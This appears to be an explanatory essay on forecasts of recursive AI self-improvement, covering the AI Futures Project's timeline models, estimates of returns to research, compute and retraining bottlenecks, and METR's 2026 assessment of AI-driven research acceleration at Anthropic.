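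In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. Its milestones include a superintelligent AI researcher, AI that matches the top human experts at almost every cognitive task (TED-AI, for "top-expert-dominating"), and artificial superintelligence.

The new model gives a slower takeoff than *AI 2027*, which had a median of about one year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

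Most of the change comes from a different estimate of how quickly research taste improves, based on how fast AI has crossed the human range on other measures. In the older model, each doubling of the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the middle case of the new model, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take just over three years at 0.7 and 26 years at 1.2. The new model predicts faster progress than this because it also includes growing computing power and better coding.

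The updated model also predicts automated coding later: with median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The earlier version had mistakenly left out the growing difficulty of software research, and it had a bug that exaggerated AI's early help. Both corrections support a longer period of partial automation.

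Several newspapers overstated how much the AI Futures Project's forecast had changed by comparing the old scenario's most likely year with the new model's median. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

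In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that uses how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo weighed a METR study that found a speed-up of at most 1.2 times against a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4 times, and his median estimate was 2 times. He guessed that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times.

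The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, which is closer to what the Anthropic surveys suggest, makes the date more than six months earlier.

The full model is somewhat faster because the doubling time shrinks as AI speeds up research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update copied these dates from its website, for Kokotajlo's inputs and the method based on programmers' speed:

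| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | November 2026 | October 2027 | May 2031 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | April 2027 | November 2028 | September 2036 |

The medians are 13 months apart, but the reader also noticed that a single run of the model with median inputs put the milestones only seven months apart, in November 2027 and June 2028. As with the surveys, the difference between two median dates is not necessarily the median time between the milestones.

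Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With his inputs, the model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought was too confident.

The August version also includes the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast. It states for the first time that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would make them later.

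They also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened, and concluded that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario had correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026. It had wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, and had overestimated security at the leading AI company. Its largest error was in its forecast of public interest in AI, as measured by one survey.

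This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but it covers only the years before the superhuman coder. The prediction that AI would go from superhuman coder to researcher in about four months was not due to be tested in 2026.

### Guesses and curves

Critics have mainly objected to the guessed inputs and the assumed shape of the growth curve. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept much of the criticism of the inputs. They added a disclaimer to *Takeoff Forecast* that it relies substantially on intuition, and argued that there isn't enough evidence to avoid relying on it. They think a model is still useful because it shows readers which guesses matter and lets them put in their own.

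That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it gives little reason to trust the answer. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about takeoff mainly because they make different guesses about how fast research taste improves. Much of their disagreement about the date of automated coding comes from different intuitions about where coding AI is heading.

The shape of the curve matters because the December model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's time horizons. This requires assumptions about how long a horizon the coder needs and whether successive doublings get faster. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or the coder would need a 100-year horizon. As an illustration, suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months.

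| Each doubling takes | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.0 year | 2.5 years |
| The same time | 1.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 1.3 years | 8.9 years |

The shape hardly matters if a month is enough, but it changes the answer by more than six years if the coder needs a century. The effect can be even larger in the real model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warned that changing the number that controls the shape could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A reader of the blogger titotal's critique of the earlier *AI 2027* models pointed to the same number in the new model.

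METR suspected in its note that time horizons were too poorly defined to determine the shape, and preferred direct estimates of how much AI speeds people up. Its own simpler model projects 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. But the model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it can't be used to estimate how long AI might be able to code without having research taste.

Lifland had already looked at this problem in May 2025, when he added an analysis of the curve's shape to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) after receiving feedback, and made his dates somewhat later. He and Kokotajlo still favour doublings that get faster. They reason that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite, which it never does if every doubling takes the same time. This is a good argument that doublings will eventually get faster, but it doesn't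 show that this will happen soon.

Their more practical reply was to rely less on time horizons. By August they had three ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, based on horizons, programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. They found this encouraging, but the same people had chosen the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards the answers they expected.

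Readers of the August update doubted both of the new methods. One pointed out that revenue can rise from business pilots and financing deals while AI's abilities stay the same. Another objected that a large speed-up for programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them, since zero programmers multiplied by any number is still zero. The reply was that AI is continuously taking over more of the work, so the speed-up does indicate how close it is to doing all of it.

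This disagreement matters for the intermediate period, which lasts until AI can do the final tasks. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do them. If the share of coding tasks AI can do approached 100% without ever reaching it, programmers could become enormously faster, but the automated coder would never arrive. The authors consider this unrealistic, and they are probably right in the long run, but the data on programmers' speed can't show when AI will be able to do the final tasks.

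Kokotajlo and Lifland also answered the argument that any task AI can't speed up will limit the whole process. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't make it faster. If AI chose experiments that were each three times as valuable, progress would still triple. But this reply depends on AI having better research taste than people. During the intermediate period, people may still be choosing the experiments, and the slow tasks would then limit progress much as the critics say.

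### Where everyday competence fits

The models' main results look contradictory until one compares their starting and finishing points.

| Model | Starts when AI can do | Ends when AI can do | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, whole economy | 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 3 years |
| Davidson, research | 20% of software and hardware research | All of it | 5 years |
| *AI 2027* | The best programmer's job | The best AI researcher's job | 0.3 years |
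| AI Futures, August 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs | All of a company's coding | All of AI research | 7 or 13 months |

Davidson's intervals are longer largely because they start much earlier. By the time AI can do all of a company's coding, much of the work of automating research is already done.

An AI with everyday competence could probably do more than 20% of cognitive tasks but far fewer than all of them, so it would appear somewhere inside Davidson's gap. If it appears halfway across the gap in the earlier example, and self-programming AI needs the whole 10,000-fold increase, the intermediate period lasts nine months if growth speeds up and four years if it stays slow. The period could be even shorter if research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

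The AI Futures model has no milestone for everyday competence. Its closest measure of broad ability, TED-AI, is far more demanding, because it requires AI that could do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States at least as well as top experts. The reader who copied Kokotajlo's dates also noticed that his overall median for TED-AI was November 2028, only a month before his median for the superhuman AI researcher, which would fully automate AI research.

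AI could still reach ordinary competence years before the automated coder or the superhuman AI researcher arrives. If it did so for mental tasks in mid-2025, for example, the intermediate period would last about three and a half years, based on Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher. More than two of those years would pass before the automated coder arrived, so the short takeoff in these models covers only the last part of the period.

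A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) expected the automated coder earlier than Lifland did and TED-AI later, which implies a longer gap between the two.

A more basic disagreement is whether coding and research will be automated before most other work. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it after general labour. That order would produce a real period in which AI is broadly capable but can't improve its own software. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that research needs broad abilities, but expected companies to automate it early because they have strong reasons to, can easily get the data and don't need robots. Progress in coding since then has favoured their view.

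There is less evidence about research taste. Halstead reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If AI does as well on tasks without checkable answers, self-programming AI could come very soon after an automated coder.

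## Whether partly automated research shortens the wait, 2025–2026

In the models of Davidson and the AI Futures Project, AI helps with AI research long before it can do all of the research itself, and this help brings self-programming AI sooner. How much sooner depends largely on the work AI still can't do.

### Fast tasks and slow tasks

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes eight days for the first part and 20 for the second, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call the general formula Amdahl's law:

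speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how much faster that share goes.

| Share AI speeds up | Whole, if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole, if it goes 100 times faster | Whole, if it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
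| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A programmer's own speed-up is therefore a poor guide to how much faster the whole field is moving.

If the research needed to end the intermediate period would take humans alone ten years, and the share of it that AI does ten times faster rises evenly from half at the start to all of it at the end, the period would last three and a quarter years. The first half of the research would take two thirds of that time. If AI did its share instantly, the period would still last two and a half years. If AI's share stayed at half until the end, the period would last five and a half years, or five if AI did its half instantly.

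Partial automation can shorten the wait a great deal, but extending AI to more research tasks helps much more than making it faster at those it can already do.

The formula assumes that people keep doing research in the same way, but they would probably shift towards methods that use a lot of cheap AI work, such as writing five versions of a program and testing only the most promising. This shift would raise the speed-up, although checking AI output lowers it. If checking adds ten days to the 20, the project in the example goes only 2.6 times as fast.

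### Returns to research

Once AI does all the research, progress depends on whether AI improves faster than new discoveries get harder. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If r is 1.2, cumulative effort has to grow 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times for software efficiency to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If research effort is proportional to software efficiency and nothing else slows it down, each doubling takes

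2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Three doublings (8-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 8.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 9 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12.5 months | 13 years |

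Progress keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, although AI keeps improving itself even then. The value of r has little effect on the first few doublings but a very large effect on later ones.

These figures apply only after full automation, because doubling the software's efficiency during the intermediate period doesn't double the number of people doing research. With an r of 1.2, if a fixed group of people did all the research with fixed equipment, each doubling would take 1.78 times as long as the last. AI companies have avoided that slowdown by hiring more people and buying more computers. An r above 1 therefore can't by itself make the intermediate period short.

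*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats the same question with two numbers instead of one:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research labour. λ measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and labour grows in proportion to A, growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, software has to double about 8.5 times before it is improving ten times as fast. If efficiency initially triples every year, those doublings take about two years, compared with more than five if the growth rate stayed constant.

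### Estimates from papers and payrolls

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

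The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Training a large model may take hundreds of people and produce no paper, and language models also benefit from research in other fields. For example, they use "residual connections", an idea that came in large part from computer vision research.

For their other estimate, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff grew 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model software grew threefold. As doublings per year, these are 1.88, 1.23 and 1.59. Computing power took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it a weight of 0.67. That gives

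r = 1.59 / (0.67 × 1.88 + 0.33 × 1.23) ≈ 0.95

This calculation leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast software has improved, which nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of the same ability. They range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction per year. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Putting these rates into Ho and Whitfill's calculation gives very different values of r.

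| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | r if computing power stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The last column uses a correction that Ho and Whitfill proposed. If computing power doesn't grow and has a weight of two thirds, doubling the AI workforce adds only a third of a doubling to research effort, so the correction divides r by three. All of their own estimates fell below 1 after this correction.

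Forethought's estimates are similarly wide. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden started from the historical record, adjusted it by judgement, and used a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last if r were 0.4, and 0.6 times as long if r were 3.6. They thought there was about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

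Even a precise value of r would come from a period when research effort was growing a few-fold a year, so applying it to an AI workforce that grows a thousandfold is a big extrapolation. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that the usual model has no limit on how many researchers can work at once, so infinitely many would finish everything immediately. Real researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The model also treats a more efficient AI as more copies of the same AI, but a million copies of a poor researcher may be less useful than one good researcher.

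### Experiments need computers

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and better software can't supply more of them. Davidson described this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a formula that economists use for two inputs that partly replace each other:

research output = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour, K is computing power, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other, which gets harder as ρ becomes more negative. Davidson found that with ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The equal weights in the formula above give almost the same limit.

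| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.0 times | 7.7 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The bottom row matches the 50% row in the Amdahl's law table because, at that value of ρ, half of the work can't go any faster. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. This uncertainty matters a great deal for an explosion, but much less while AI is adding the equivalent of ten times the human workforce, because every row then gives a speed-up of about two to three times.

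One reply is that the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI. If ρ were strongly negative, a shortage of one or the other should have nearly halted progress at some point, and it hasn't. Researchers can also design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and test ideas on small models. As software gets more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments of a given kind.

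These replies work only if small experiments are informative. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reported from his team's work at the University of Chicago that, roughly speaking, the improvements that help large models most also need the most computing power to find and confirm. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has likewise described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

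If the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, a company can run only a few of them however efficient its software becomes. This would limit progress during the intermediate period and afterwards, because people and machines would both have to wait for results. It wouldn't stop progress, though, because AI companies are still buying more computers. For the same reason, the assumption of fixed computing power in these calculations fits a sudden explosion better than a period of several years.

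### New models take time to train

A better training method adds nothing to the AI workforce until a company trains a model with it. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency needs a new model, which takes at least two months to make. In the earlier table, ten doublings took 10 months when r was 2 and 19 months when it was 1.2. With the two-month minimum, they take 21 and 22 months, so the higher r saves only one month instead of nine.

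One way around this is to shorten the training runs. If a method is twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time. Daniel Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening the runs, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use it to train a better model. Davidson concluded in 2025 that retraining would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't prevent one.

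Companies can also improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. According to a 2023 estimate that Epoch AI cites, each such improvement usually helped as much as increasing training computing power 5 to 30 times would. These improvements can take effect within weeks. There may not be enough of them to replace new models indefinitely, but they only need to last through the intermediate period. If AI is only a few improvements away from doing all of AI research, retraining may cause very little delay.

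### Ideas, data or sheer size

All the estimates of r assume that research produced the gains in software efficiency. Some of the gains may instead have come from training larger models.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, close to the size of the largest runs in their data, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data.

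So efficiency could appear to rise each year because companies were using the same few ideas at larger scales. The estimates of r would then be too high, because they would include gains that came from bigger computers rather than from research. If scale accounted for half of the doublings, for example, the r of 2.0 in the earlier table would fall to 1.0.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Epoch AI noted that the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on extending the trend by another five orders of magnitude. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, which is hard to explain by scale.

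Better data is a more likely explanation for that recent progress. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate more of it with other models and pay for practice tasks. An early example of learning from another model was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, using 3% of the computing power for training. The 3% figure leaves out the computing power used to train BERT itself, so it exaggerates the saving.

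If progress depends mostly on scale, automated researchers can't shorten the intermediate period much, because the field has to wait for new data centres. If progress depends mostly on data, they may be able to shorten the period a great deal by writing and checking practice tasks. But they would have to be good at judging work that has no automatic score, which AI still does badly.

The Epoch AI author came to see a software-driven intelligence explosion as less likely, but still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year.

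### Ord on the time between rounds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University examined how generation time, the length of one round of feedback, affects an explosion. Most models of an explosion use an equation of the form

dA/dt = k · A^q

where A is the AI's ability and k is a constant. If q is 1, growth is exponential. If it is any higher, A reaches infinity on a definite date, as the research community did in Solomonoff's equations. (When AI labour is proportional to software efficiency, q equals 2 − 1/r, so an r of 1.2 gives a q of 1.17. Both numbers have their threshold at 1.)

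Ord showed that this sharp division comes partly from the form of the equation. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log(A) because they learn a little from each other. The rate of progress is then proportional to A · log(A). Growth keeps accelerating, but A never reaches infinity.

The delay between rounds makes a much bigger difference. Take q = 2 and k = 1, with an ability that starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, ability reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose the AI improves only at the end of each round, and each round lasts one unit. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is still very fast, but when the continuous version reaches infinity, the version with rounds has only doubled.

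Nothing can reach infinity by a definite date unless the rounds keep getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if no round can take less than a month, only 17 will be finished after three years.

Ord thinks a minimum length is very likely. An AI can rewrite the program that controls its tool use in seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower loops progress too.

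He therefore expects an explosion to have several stages. At the start, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once AI does all of it and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much higher, steady percentage rate. Eventually it slows as AI approaches some limit.

The intermediate period falls mainly in the stage when AI is taking over the work. In Ord's account, progress accelerates during that stage simply because machines are replacing slower people. We should therefore expect some acceleration before full automation, whether or not a runaway explosion comes later. This acceleration is good evidence that the wait is getting shorter, but weak evidence about what happens afterward.

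For the same reason, measuring r over a few years can't settle the matter. Returns that are above 1 now could fall later, and low returns could recover. Ord regards a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how the returns are changing and how far the rounds can shrink. He also warns against relying on METR's time horizons, because an infinite horizon would only mean that AI never fails at the kinds of task METR tests.

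Progress could be dangerously fast even without these extreme curves. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, the field would make a decade of progress every year.

### Automating the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected AI to automate research relatively late. They also thought that automating research would matter less than automating the economy broadly. If progress needs both ideas and computing power, more ideas help only until computing power runs short. Chips, power stations and data centres come from the rest of the economy. AI that does ordinary work can earn the money to pay for them and eventually help build them.

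The OpenAI figures partly support this argument. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, computing power accounted for about three quarters of the growth in OpenAI's research effort, and staff for the rest. Spending that grows 3.7-fold a year increases about 190-fold in four years, and no company can sustain that growth without enormous revenue or very patient investors.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the intermediate period would tend to shorten itself. Machines with everyday competence would do paid work, the revenue would pay for more computers, and the computers would speed up the research that ends the period. But chip factories and power stations take years to build. Investors have also been paying for computers before broadly capable AI exists, so some of the benefit would arrive before the period begins.

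Their argument is stronger about the size of the eventual changes than about how long the period lasts. A new data centre may take a couple of years to plan and build. If AI needs only a few more improvements before it can do all AI research, a company could make them on the computers it already has. If it needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute, the rest of the economy will probably have to supply much of that increase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models these economic feedback loops, but leaves it to future work to estimate whether they are strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

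### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from theory and historical data, and that experiments would now be more useful. One experiment would measure how much progress comes from data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, keep the computing power the same, and see which change helps more. Studies of published models can't separate the effects of algorithms and data, because companies usually change both at once.

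They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. If a group with a tenth of the computing power improved it nearly as much, experiments would limit progress less than Davidson's formula suggests with ρ at −0.2. This test is the most useful of the proposals for the intermediate period, because companies could run it now, with people and AI working together. Companies could then repeat it as AI took over more tasks, to see whether the shortage of computing power was getting worse.

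A third proposal is to test whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could pay for it, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results secret. Ord suggests that governments could at least require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

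## What AI laboratories measured and where they slowed down, 2026

In 2026 several AI companies published figures on how much of their research AI was doing. Most of these figures are self-reported, and they are easy to misread because AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve much faster.

### Shares of code and shares of research

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code the company approved, up from low single digits in January 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes these figures alongside vaguer statements from Google and OpenAI. Google reported using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and to varying degrees in technical design and generating research ideas. OpenAI reported using it in practically every part of the company, including to train and evaluate future models.

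The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If typing code took a fifth of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would work only 25% faster. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude, the company's AI model, started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure is based on lines of code and ignores their quality.

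In September, Anthropic released a figure that bears more directly on the question, reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that AI completes the work by itself while people supervise only at a high level. The share was 1% in March. A straight line through the two figures would reach 100% around the end of 2027, but AI presumably took over the easiest work first. Even 100% wouldn't quite end the intermediate period, because people would still be supervising.

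If AI did 26% of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A bigger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small.

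Anthropic has also reported evidence about the research taste of its own models, comparing Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This counts against the view that AI can write programs but can't judge what to do next. Still, picking a good next step in a project that someone else has chosen is easier than choosing the project.

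AI also still fails at some ordinary research work. GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced people hours or days. Naam's figures from inside the companies show reliable success only on tasks of 9 to 16 minutes, which suggests the same unevenness.

### A doubling of the pace

None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving, and for most of the year outsiders had little evidence about that. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its case. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and wording, and partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had missed the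 possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

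The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have been a fairer summary. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

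METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR's staff interviewed Anthropic's researchers and studied the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

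METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated AI accounted for about 80% of it, though METR considered that figure very uncertain. On those figures, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 12 and the 1.9 can both be right. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole goes about 1.85 times as fast.

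| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Self-reported by the company |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Self-reported by the company |
| Share of AI research that AI leads, August 2026 | 26% | Self-reported by the company |
| Productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff estimates, reported by METR |
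| Growth in test scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | METR's estimate from company data |

The last row is the best evidence so far that partial automation is shortening the wait, but it has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR allowed for such problems by giving a wider range for the true speed-up, from 1.3 to 3.

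The result also relies on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the released models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos and steady progress otherwise. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model, to 1.9. Few people had predicted a figure this high. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

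Three of those unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A company can train several models at once, so these dates are a poor guide to how long one round of the feedback takes. If each model had helped to build the next, Ord's generation time would be down to a month or two.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

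METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Anthropic had a sensible reason to redact the analysis behind that statement, but the redaction means outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR looked for or how closely it looked. Those details matter most for estimating how long the intermediate period might last.

A doubled pace would halve the remaining wait. If AI needed four more years of progress at the old pace before it could do all of AI research, the wait would be two years at the new pace, or about fifteen months if the pace kept doubling every year. METR's figures can't show how much progress is still needed, and at the time of the study people were still making the most important contributions to training.

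### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Progress that has doubled in speed may not keep getting faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors ask when AI could keep progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

It depends on a loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the software. The acceleration sustains itself if

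return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software efficiency > 1

The first quantity is the returns to research, r, estimated here by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple every year, so r is 1. To estimate the third quantity, they compare the scores of existing models with the computing power used to train them. Raising effective compute by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) adds about 6.5 points to the index, so doubling it adds about 4.5.

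They have almost no direct evidence about the middle quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × extra effort × 6.5 > 1, so extra effort > 0.15

With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. One doubling of efficiency makes AI 4.5 ECI points better, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort. Spread evenly, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

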